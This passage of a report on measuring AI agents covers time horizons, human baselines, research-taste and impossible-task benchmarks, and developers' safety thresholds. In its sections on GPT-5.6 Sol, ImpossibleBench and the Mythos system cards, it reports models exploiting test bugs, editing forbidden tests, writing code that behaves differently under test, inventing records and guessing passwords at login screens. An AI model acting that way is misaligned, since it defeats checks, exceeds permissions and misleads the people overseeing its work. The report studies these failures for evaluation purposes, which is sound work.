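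Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives another reason not to take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The longer a task is, the more likely METR guessed its length instead of timing people doing it. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

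Statistical choices can also affect the newest models' results more than those of older models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Two months later, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks.

### Three answers for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June ran into a different problem. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. METR (2026) detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

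| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each rule has a drawback. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as successes gives an agent credit for a week of software engineering when it found a bug in the test.

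METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR published its next results on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. The longer tasks make it easier to tell strong models apart, but the measured horizons depend on those estimates. If the estimates are twice the true values, a horizon of 40 hours is really 20.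 The trend would be affected less, since at the current rate an error of that size changes the date when models reach a given horizon by only 3.6 months.

### Tasks that have no length

METR could time people on more of the long tasks, but the working hours required rise quickly. To get three successful attempts at each of 20 month-long tasks, it would need 120 attempts if half of them failed after using the full month. Those attempts would take about 20,000 hours of skilled work, roughly eight times the total for the 2025 study.

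Leaving out failed attempts also distorts the measurements. Suppose ten specialists try a task. Four finish in about 25 hours, and six give up after 40. METR's method would rate the task at about 25 hours, although most specialists needed more than 40. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It acknowledges that its estimates would be longer if it treated a failure after 40 hours as evidence that the task takes more than 40.

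If all ten specialists give up, there are no completion times to average. The researchers know only that the task would take these people more than 40 hours. They might have needed 41 hours or ten years, or they might never have solved it. An agent that solves the task has done something the specialists didn't, but researchers can't convert that into a time horizon without making up a human completion time.

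Even when a human eventually completes a task, the time they took may not be a good measure of its length. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 350 years. Until he succeeded, the task had no length in METR's sense. It could now be assigned a length of seven years, but that leaves out the decades of other people's work that his proof relied on, and few other mathematicians could have done it even in seventy years. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises a similar doubt about whether the difficulty of discovering something like the laws of electromagnetism can be expressed in units of time at all.

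METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel within an hour. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new fault. Some of the hardest problems may not be long in this sense either, if the difficulty is in having one good idea.

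### What a sound human baseline states

An agent's time horizon depends on which people are timed doing the tasks. In one experiment in the 2025 study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. If a repair takes a maintainer one hour and a contractor ten, an agent that can only just complete it has a horizon of one hour or ten, depending on which person is the reference. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who knows the field but not the project.

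Many comparisons with people don't provide enough detail to be interpreted this way. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly, even though developers often describe models as "superhuman". *HumanVQA* found the same weakness in its audit of image-and-text benchmarks.

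Besides the time limit, tools and pay, the report of a human baseline should describe who took part, how they were chosen, how familiar they were with the material and what instructions they had. It should also give the number of people who tried and the number who succeeded. Whether participants could use AI is increasingly important to report, since a "human" score may now come from a person with a chatbot. Any estimates should be marked so that readers can distinguish them from measured values.

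An agent's time horizon depends as much on the type of task as on the people it is compared with. According to METR, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. "A one-week horizon" is therefore incomplete without the type of task, just as SAE's "Level 4" is incomplete without an operational design domain (ODD).

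### Comparing costs instead of time

METR has also looked for measures that stay useful for longer. One is the expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) defines as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

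These invented figures show how the measure works for people and agents trying to make a program run faster:

| Budget | People | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% faster | 6% faster | 8% faster |
| $10,000 | 10% faster | 12% faster | 20% faster |
| $50,000 | 20% faster | 15% faster | 30% faster |

The older agent is better value than people on a small budget but worse on a large one, so its expenditure horizon lies somewhere between $10,000 and $50,000. The newer agent is better value than people at every budget shown. If that remains true at higher budgets, it has no finite expenditure horizon.

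In a July review of such measures, METR (2026) notes that the relative cost of reaching a fixed score is still useful here. A 20% improvement costs $50,000 with people and $10,000 with the newer agent, a ratio of five. If a later agent did it for $2,000, the ratio would rise to 25. But this works only for results that people have achieved, and the table has no human cost for a 30% improvement.

Another option is to replace the unaided human as the baseline with a person using an earlier model. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

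Researchers can repeat this comparison for each new model, however far models surpass unaided people. But it doesn't show how much the person contributed, because a model that could do the whole job by itself might produce the same speed-up as one that needed an expert's guidance. The pilot also used only one task.

### Research taste in TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) kept a human baseline but chose tasks on which a model can go well beyond it. They tested how well AI systems and people choose experiments, an ability they call experimental research taste. This ability matters in AI research because experiments use scarce computing time, and a researcher who learns more from each one needs to run fewer.

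The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The person or model then uses the results to plan the next experiment. This continues until they have used 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Because the same agent does the coding for everyone tested, a model can't do better just by being a better programmer.

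Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks. They paid each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

The main score, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time two researchers need for the same result. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7 on the seven tasks that neither model refused, but its interval extended below 1, so it may have been no better than the experts.

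The 24 experts were divided among eight tasks, so each baseline was the best of about three people on average. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore does not mean that Opus 5.5 beat the best of 24 people on every task. A larger group would probably have set a higher standard, since on the bell curve in the earlier example, the best of three people would score only about 113, compared with 138 for the best of 100.

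The multiplier also doesn't measure how far a model improves on the expert's final result. If one model matches that result after 20 hours and then improves on it slightly, while another matches it after 20 hours and then triples it, both have a multiplier of 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn get around this by comparing each model with GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the human experts, whichever is closest to it in release date. They then convert the result into human units. If Opus 5.0 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model would have a multiplier of 3. Researchers could extend this chain with new references as models improve, much as chess programs can raise their Elo ratings by playing each other. But each link adds uncertainty, and the final number no longer compares the model directly with a person.

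A second score, the performance multiplier, compares only the final results, ignoring chip time. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result without improving the final result nearly as fast, and someone who saw only the compute trend could easily overestimate how fast final results will improve.

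TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the most valuable part of a scientist's judgement. Its tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike research where an answer takes months. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair.

### Open problems in mathematics

Some measures need no human score, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Unsolved mathematical problems don't need one either, because a proof is right or wrong even if no one has found one before, and Lean can check any proof written in its language.

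In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled one such problem by disproving a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The conjecture concerns the unit-distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. METR mentions the result in its review of measures.

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five, which is the maximum. For large numbers of points, the maximum is much harder to find. Erdős conjectured that it grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

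No person had settled the conjecture, so METR's method would have no human working time from which to estimate the task's length. Mathematicians could still check the model's disproof.

For decades, mathematicians who tried to prove the conjecture couldn't know whether the task was very hard or impossible. The model's disproof showed that it was impossible. No mathematician or machine could have passed a test that accepted only a proof, so the test would also have to accept a disproof for the model's solution to count.

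Even that wording doesn't guarantee an answer. Mathematicians have shown that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. No agent, however capable, could prove or disprove it from those axioms.

A single solved problem is also limited evidence of a model's ability. Interpreting it requires knowing how many attempts failed, how much computing was used and how much mathematicians helped. Fame is a poor guide to difficulty, since an obscure problem may be harder than a famous one, and a famous one may have stayed open partly because few people thought it worth another year of work.

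Researchers can fill some of these gaps by running a model repeatedly on one problem. METR cites OpenAI's results for the unit-distance problem, which show how the chance of a solution changes with the amount of computing a model uses. METR also describes cost-of-pass, a measure that doesn't depend on how a person would do. It divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $500 and succeeds 2% of the time, a solution costs $25,000 on average. A model that succeeded 20% of the time at the same price per attempt would bring this down to $2,500.

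An open problem is a clean test only until its solution is published online, because later models may have learned the solution in training. Checking must also be cheap and reliable. At a 2% success rate, an agent fails an average of 49 times for each success. If a mathematician had to spend a week checking each failed attempt, the checking would cost far more than the attempts themselves.

### Work that software can't mark

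Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. METR's November update included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links models' weaker performance on such tasks to training. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for code or mathematics that software has checked, but this is harder when success is vaguely defined or slow to appear.

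Models that lead on benchmarks can still fall short at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

People can mark such work, but then their judgement limits the test. Anthropic describes a benchmark called TASTE, in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. For each of the 92 pairs, the correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of these answers.

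Suppose the researchers preferred the worse proposal in ten of the pairs. A model that recognised the better proposal every time would score 82 out of 92, while a model that always agreed with the researchers would score 92. TasteVal avoids this problem because it runs the experiments and measures the results. Doing the same for TASTE would mean carrying out both proposals in every pair and waiting, perhaps for years, to find out which was more useful.

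## How AI agents behave when a task cannot be done

When a task is impossible, the best an agent can usually do is recognise the problem, report it and stop, much as a robotaxi should stop before deep floodwater. Researchers test whether agents do this by making tasks impossible on purpose, so they know the right response in advance.

### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents software tests that conflict with the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that doubles a number, while a test expects it to turn 2 into 5. An agent can pass that test only by violating the specification. The researchers told agents to put the specification first, so any pass shows that an agent violated its instructions. They call the share of passes the cheating rate, which would ideally be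 0%.

The researchers adapted 103 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects. They made two impossible versions of each task. One changes a single expected answer, and the other keeps the original test but adds a contradictory one, so that the same input must produce, for example, both 4 and 5. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the new tests, and discarded any version that either one passed.

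The eight models were GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, three Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

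On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when it was told to stop and explain if a test was flawed. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

On SWE-bench, agents had similar instructions to stop, but the software kept returning their failed work for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the session by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on the lack of this option. Adding it also slightly lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

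A cheating rate of 0% doesn't show that an agent recognised the contradiction. An agent that makes ten honest attempts and runs out of turns gets the same 0% as one that reports the contradiction immediately, though the second is much more useful to a programmer.

### Computer tasks that should end in "FAIL"

OSWorld, published in 2024, tests agents on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. People could solve about 72.4% of them, according to *OSUniverse* (2025), while the best agent at the time solved 12.2%. Some tasks are infeasible, for example because they require a feature the program doesn't have.

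*AnyAct* (2026) uses 198 OSWorld tasks, 21 of which are infeasible. It explains that an agent gets one point on an infeasible task if its final action is to declare failure, and none otherwise. An agent that declared failure at the start of every task would therefore score 10.6% on these 198 tasks, and 38% on the 26 tasks for the image editor GIMP, ten of which are infeasible. Even if all the other OSWorld tasks were feasible, it would score 5.7% overall, almost half the best agent's result in 2024.

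The rule also scores only the final action. On an infeasible task, an agent could delete half the user's files, declare failure and still get the full point. On a feasible task, giving up earns zero, the same as trying and failing, so an agent that is stuck loses nothing by declaring the task infeasible.

A single verdict is even less suitable for long jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that they take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them perfectly but scored 54.8% with partial credit. If one step in such a workflow were impossible, the most helpful agent would finish the steps that didn't depend on it and report the impossible one.

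### Questions without an answer

Chatbots face a similar problem with unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. The questions have unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective answers, missing details or an unclear purpose. In one, a dog's owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight or saying it doesn't know.

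Only some of these questions are strictly impossible to answer. The owner can weigh the dog, so the model should ask for its weight and then answer. More detail from the user would not help with a question whose answer nobody knows.

The models abstained almost perfectly on one dataset of known unknowns but almost never on a medical one, and larger models did little better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Recognising a limit is a separate ability from reporting it. These two models sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report this in their answers.

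These rates are out of date, since they describe models such as GPT-4o and o1. They are also approximate, because Kirichenko and colleagues used an AI judge that was right about 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

### Results for 2026 models

Developers now run their own tests with impossible tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one set of tests in coding and another in desktop computer use. In the desktop set, a user might ask the model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should ask the user what to do, but it might write a new email and forward that. When asked to tag a nonexistent entry in a project's issue list, Mythos Preview sometimes created the entry first.

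*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on the impossible coding tasks, or 20% when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. On the desktop tasks, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time with neutral instructions and 3.8% when told not to. These tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the figures don't show how much models have improved since 2025.

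Models did much worse in a later test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes desktop tasks in which the model starts at a login screen without a password. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess or otherwise obtain login details in every trial. Mythos 5.1 took more extreme measures to get around the obstacle in about 20% of trials.

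Anthropic found that some training tasks had rewarded this behaviour by showing models a login screen, giving them no password, and crediting those that got past it. The company then audited its computer-use training tasks and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It removed those tasks from future training until it could fix them.

The login tasks are impossible only if the agent follows the rules. An agent that guesses the password can finish the work, so a test that checks only the finished work would count a break-in as a success. The task description therefore has to include what the agent is allowed to do.

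In everyday use, such behaviour appears to be much rarer. Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of internal completions. The two figures are compatible, because most everyday tasks aren't blocked from the start. But Anthropic lists impossible tasks as a potential blind spot of its automated behaviour tests and thinks many more scenarios would be useful.

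OpenAI reported a similar problem in its system card for GPT-5.6, where it found that the model goes beyond what users intend in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 does. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as sometimes "overly persistent". The article puts the highest rate of misaligned behaviour at about 0.25% of real coding tasks.

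Newer models also differ in how readily they admit ignorance. Mythos 5.1 abstains on factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models that cheat more as agents also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence of a shared tendency, since developers' priorities could explain both.

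### Persisting and giving up

An agent can err by persisting with an impossible task or by giving up on a feasible one. A single success rate can hide both errors. Suppose three agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 20 are impossible, and get a point for each task they complete and each impossible task they report as impossible.

| | Persistent agent | Balanced agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
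| **80 feasible tasks** | | | |
| Completed | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Gave up | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Tried and failed | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| **20 impossible tasks** | | | |
| Reported as impossible | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Persisted | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| **Score out of 100** | **60** | **60** | **60** |

All three score 60, but they would suit different jobs. The persistent agent might be best at searching for a faster algorithm in a sealed test environment, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. It would be a poor choice for changing customer records. The cautious agent never keeps working on an impossible task, but its reports that a task can't be done are right only a third of the time, compared with three-quarters for the balanced agent.

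The score also depends on how many impossible tasks the test includes. If five of the 100 tasks were impossible and the error rates stayed the same, the persistent agent would score about 71 and the cautious one about 53. If 50 were impossible, the persistent agent would score about 38 and the cautious one about 75.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools that several models had all used to complete them. For example, an agent might have to make a payment without access to the payment system. They told each model to decide first whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't, then measured how often it wrongly continued.

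| Model | Success on the original tasks | Wrongly continued on infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate of the nine models, and GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping. On a mixture of 80 feasible and 20 infeasible tasks, these rates would give them almost the same combined score, about 57 and 56. GPT-5.5 used about 4.5 times as many tokens when it failed to stop as when it stopped early.

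The rate of wrongly continuing fell to 2.6% when a Qwen model planned the work and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the planner has to list the tools it needs before starting, which exposes any that are missing. But a planner that rejected every task would reduce this rate to zero, so the figure is meaningful only alongside the rate of giving up on feasible tasks. The success rate in the table doesn't provide that, because giving up and trying but failing both count as failures.

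Some of the infeasible labels are also wrong. Two reviewers checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed 94.7% as infeasible. The rest could have been done with another tool, so an agent was right to continue with them. The paper also reports that models correctly completed many infeasible tasks, perhaps by remembering answers from training. However, its counts of these successes match the numbers of tasks on which the models wrongly continued, so it is unclear how many attempts produced a correct answer.

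### When nobody knows whether a task is possible

*HERA* (2026) describes a more careful way to label tasks. Each task comes in a feasible and an infeasible version with the same goal. The researchers run a solution to the feasible version, then check whether any other permitted approach could get around the obstacle in the infeasible one. They don't accept a model's failure alone as proof that a task is infeasible.

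Outside a benchmark, no one has made the task impossible on purpose, so a user who asks an agent to find a missing €40 may not know whether the record still exists. Other people's failed searches don't prove that it's gone.

An evaluator can check an agent's reasons for saying a task cannot be done. If the agent reports that a bank deleted a record, someone can ask the bank. If it reports that two requirements contradict each other, the user can read them. If it has only searched for the record and found nothing, it should list where it looked and leave open whether the record exists.

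An agent can also have good reason to stop without knowing whether the task is possible. Suppose another hour of searching costs €5 and has a 2% chance of finding the €40. The expected gain is 80 cents, so the agent should stop even if the record exists. If the missing amount were €4,000, the expected gain would be €80 and another hour would be worthwhile.

Evaluators could test an agent's estimates of its chance of success by making it continue with a random sample of the tasks it wanted to abandon. If it gave each a 2% chance of success in the next hour, about 20 out of 1,000 should succeed in that time. This test requires no human baseline or label for each task. It would show whether the agent gives up too early at that budget, but not whether the tasks it still fails are impossible.

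### What a level would need to specify

A level that says only that an agent "knows its limits" would be hard to test. A more useful description would state how reliably the agent detects a task it can't complete, what it does next and what state it leaves behind. For the invoice agent from the earlier example, it might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection | Reports at least 95% of invoices that have no matching order, and wrongly gives up on no more than 3% of the others |
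| Next action | Makes no payment, tells the accounts clerk what is missing and waits |
| State left behind | No partial payments or invented orders, and a list of every change |

The detection rates apply only to the kinds of invoice in the test. Demonstrating them also requires more impossible tasks than many benchmarks contain. An agent would have to recognise 59 impossible tasks in a row to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of them. Recognising all 21 infeasible OSWorld tasks would support a rate of only about 87% at the same confidence.

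What an agent should do next depends on why it can't continue. If an order number is missing, the agent should ask for it. If it lacks permission, it should ask someone who can grant it. If the request contradicts itself, it should explain the contradiction. Waiting for a reply is useful only if somebody will read the message, so a description of the agent's behavior should also cover what happens when nobody replies.

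Evaluators would have to compare files, accounts and sent messages before and after the attempt to check the final state. OSWorld's rule for infeasible tasks doesn't include this comparison. The nearest equivalent in driving is the minimal risk condition, but stopping immediately isn't always the safest choice for an agent. If an agent discovers halfway through moving a customer database that the new system can't hold all the records, stopping could leave some customers missing from both systems. The agent should restore the original database before handing over, and it should have checked the new system's capacity before moving any records.

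## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

An AI agent can also do harm by completing its task, for instance if someone asks it to break into a hospital's computers. Developers of the most advanced models therefore set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many of these thresholds compare the model with people, or compare what people can do with and without its help.

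Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July and was still the latest listed on the company's policy page when it was updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. In August, the company was revising it after a breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Constantin (2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

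OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds in each area it covers. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had more levels and also covered persuasion and general autonomy.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold in this area if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold is similar, but it covers only help that enables a novice to create a known threat and goes beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

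Anthropic's higher threshold applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a new weapon without having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the policy's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, there might be hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The comparison is with what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

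This describes the people in the comparison much more precisely than SAE's "typically skilled" driver. But Anthropic gives no time limit and doesn't say how likely the team must be to succeed. The company revised this threshold in May 2026. A March 2025 version was based instead on whether a model could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. The second condition does not depend on how the model compares with a person.

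A model reaches Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

### Cyber operations

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do to a target. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the two ways a model can reach Critical. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

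Neither Critical test includes a comparison with human hackers. A model that breaks into the systems crosses the threshold regardless of how many people, if any, could do the same. Aviation regulators' limits on where an aircraft may touch down also don't depend on human performance, but those limits are numerical, while OpenAI uses the word "many".

The High threshold is vaguer because it refers to "existing bottlenecks" without a date. OpenAI gives 2021 as the baseline for biology and 2024 for AI research, but gives no baseline for cyber operations. An evaluator in 2026 has to decide whether "existing" means the bottlenecks that attackers faced in 2025 or those that remain now that many attackers use AI.

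On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. At this stage, OpenAI paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. According to Constantin, the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing.

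OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI had taken its first precautions before it was certain of this. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under the older controls for more than three weeks.

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyber operations, but Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. An earlier version, from February 2025, set the threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost or resources an attack requires.

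### Automated AI research

All three companies also watch for models that speed up AI research, because new dangers could then develop faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the doubling is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

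OpenAI's High threshold is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. OpenAI's example is making an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. A company that had only doubled its pace would need about ten weeks for the same improvement, so it could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

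Google DeepMind's framework has separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of acceleration, but the September version refers only to historical rates. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached.

"Double the pace" means fitting two years of progress into one, rather than doubling one year's gain. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training uses three times as much computing and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

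That requires far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. If computing still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of the amount of research work, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much work. Doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only about 21%.

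Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive at first. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the figure is now perhaps ten. That is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, though she considers her estimate very uncertain.

Anthropic has changed its research threshold often. In 2023 the company watched for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, and tested models on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024 it downgraded this threshold to an early checkpoint and added one for AI research. In 2025 it split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but found this increasingly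 hard to rule out with confidence and the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like.

### When a model exceeds every expert

The thresholds make five kinds of comparison:

| What is compared | Examples |
|---|---|
| A novice with and without the model | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, OpenAI's High threshold for biology |
| The model and human experts | Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, its test of replacing all its researchers |
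| The pace of research now and in the past | Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up |
| The model's effect against a stated target | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
| Expected harm with and without the model | Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber thresholds |

Comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who don't still works after the model surpasses every expert, because the comparison doesn't involve experts. However, the novices' success rate may stop rising as models improve. Suppose 100 novices try a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. One succeeds with 2021 tools, 20 with a model that advises them as well as an expert would, and 25 with a model that knows more than any expert. The last gain is small because the novices' poor manual skills are now the main obstacle. If a robot did the laboratory work, the novices' success rate could rise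 sharply without any change in the model.

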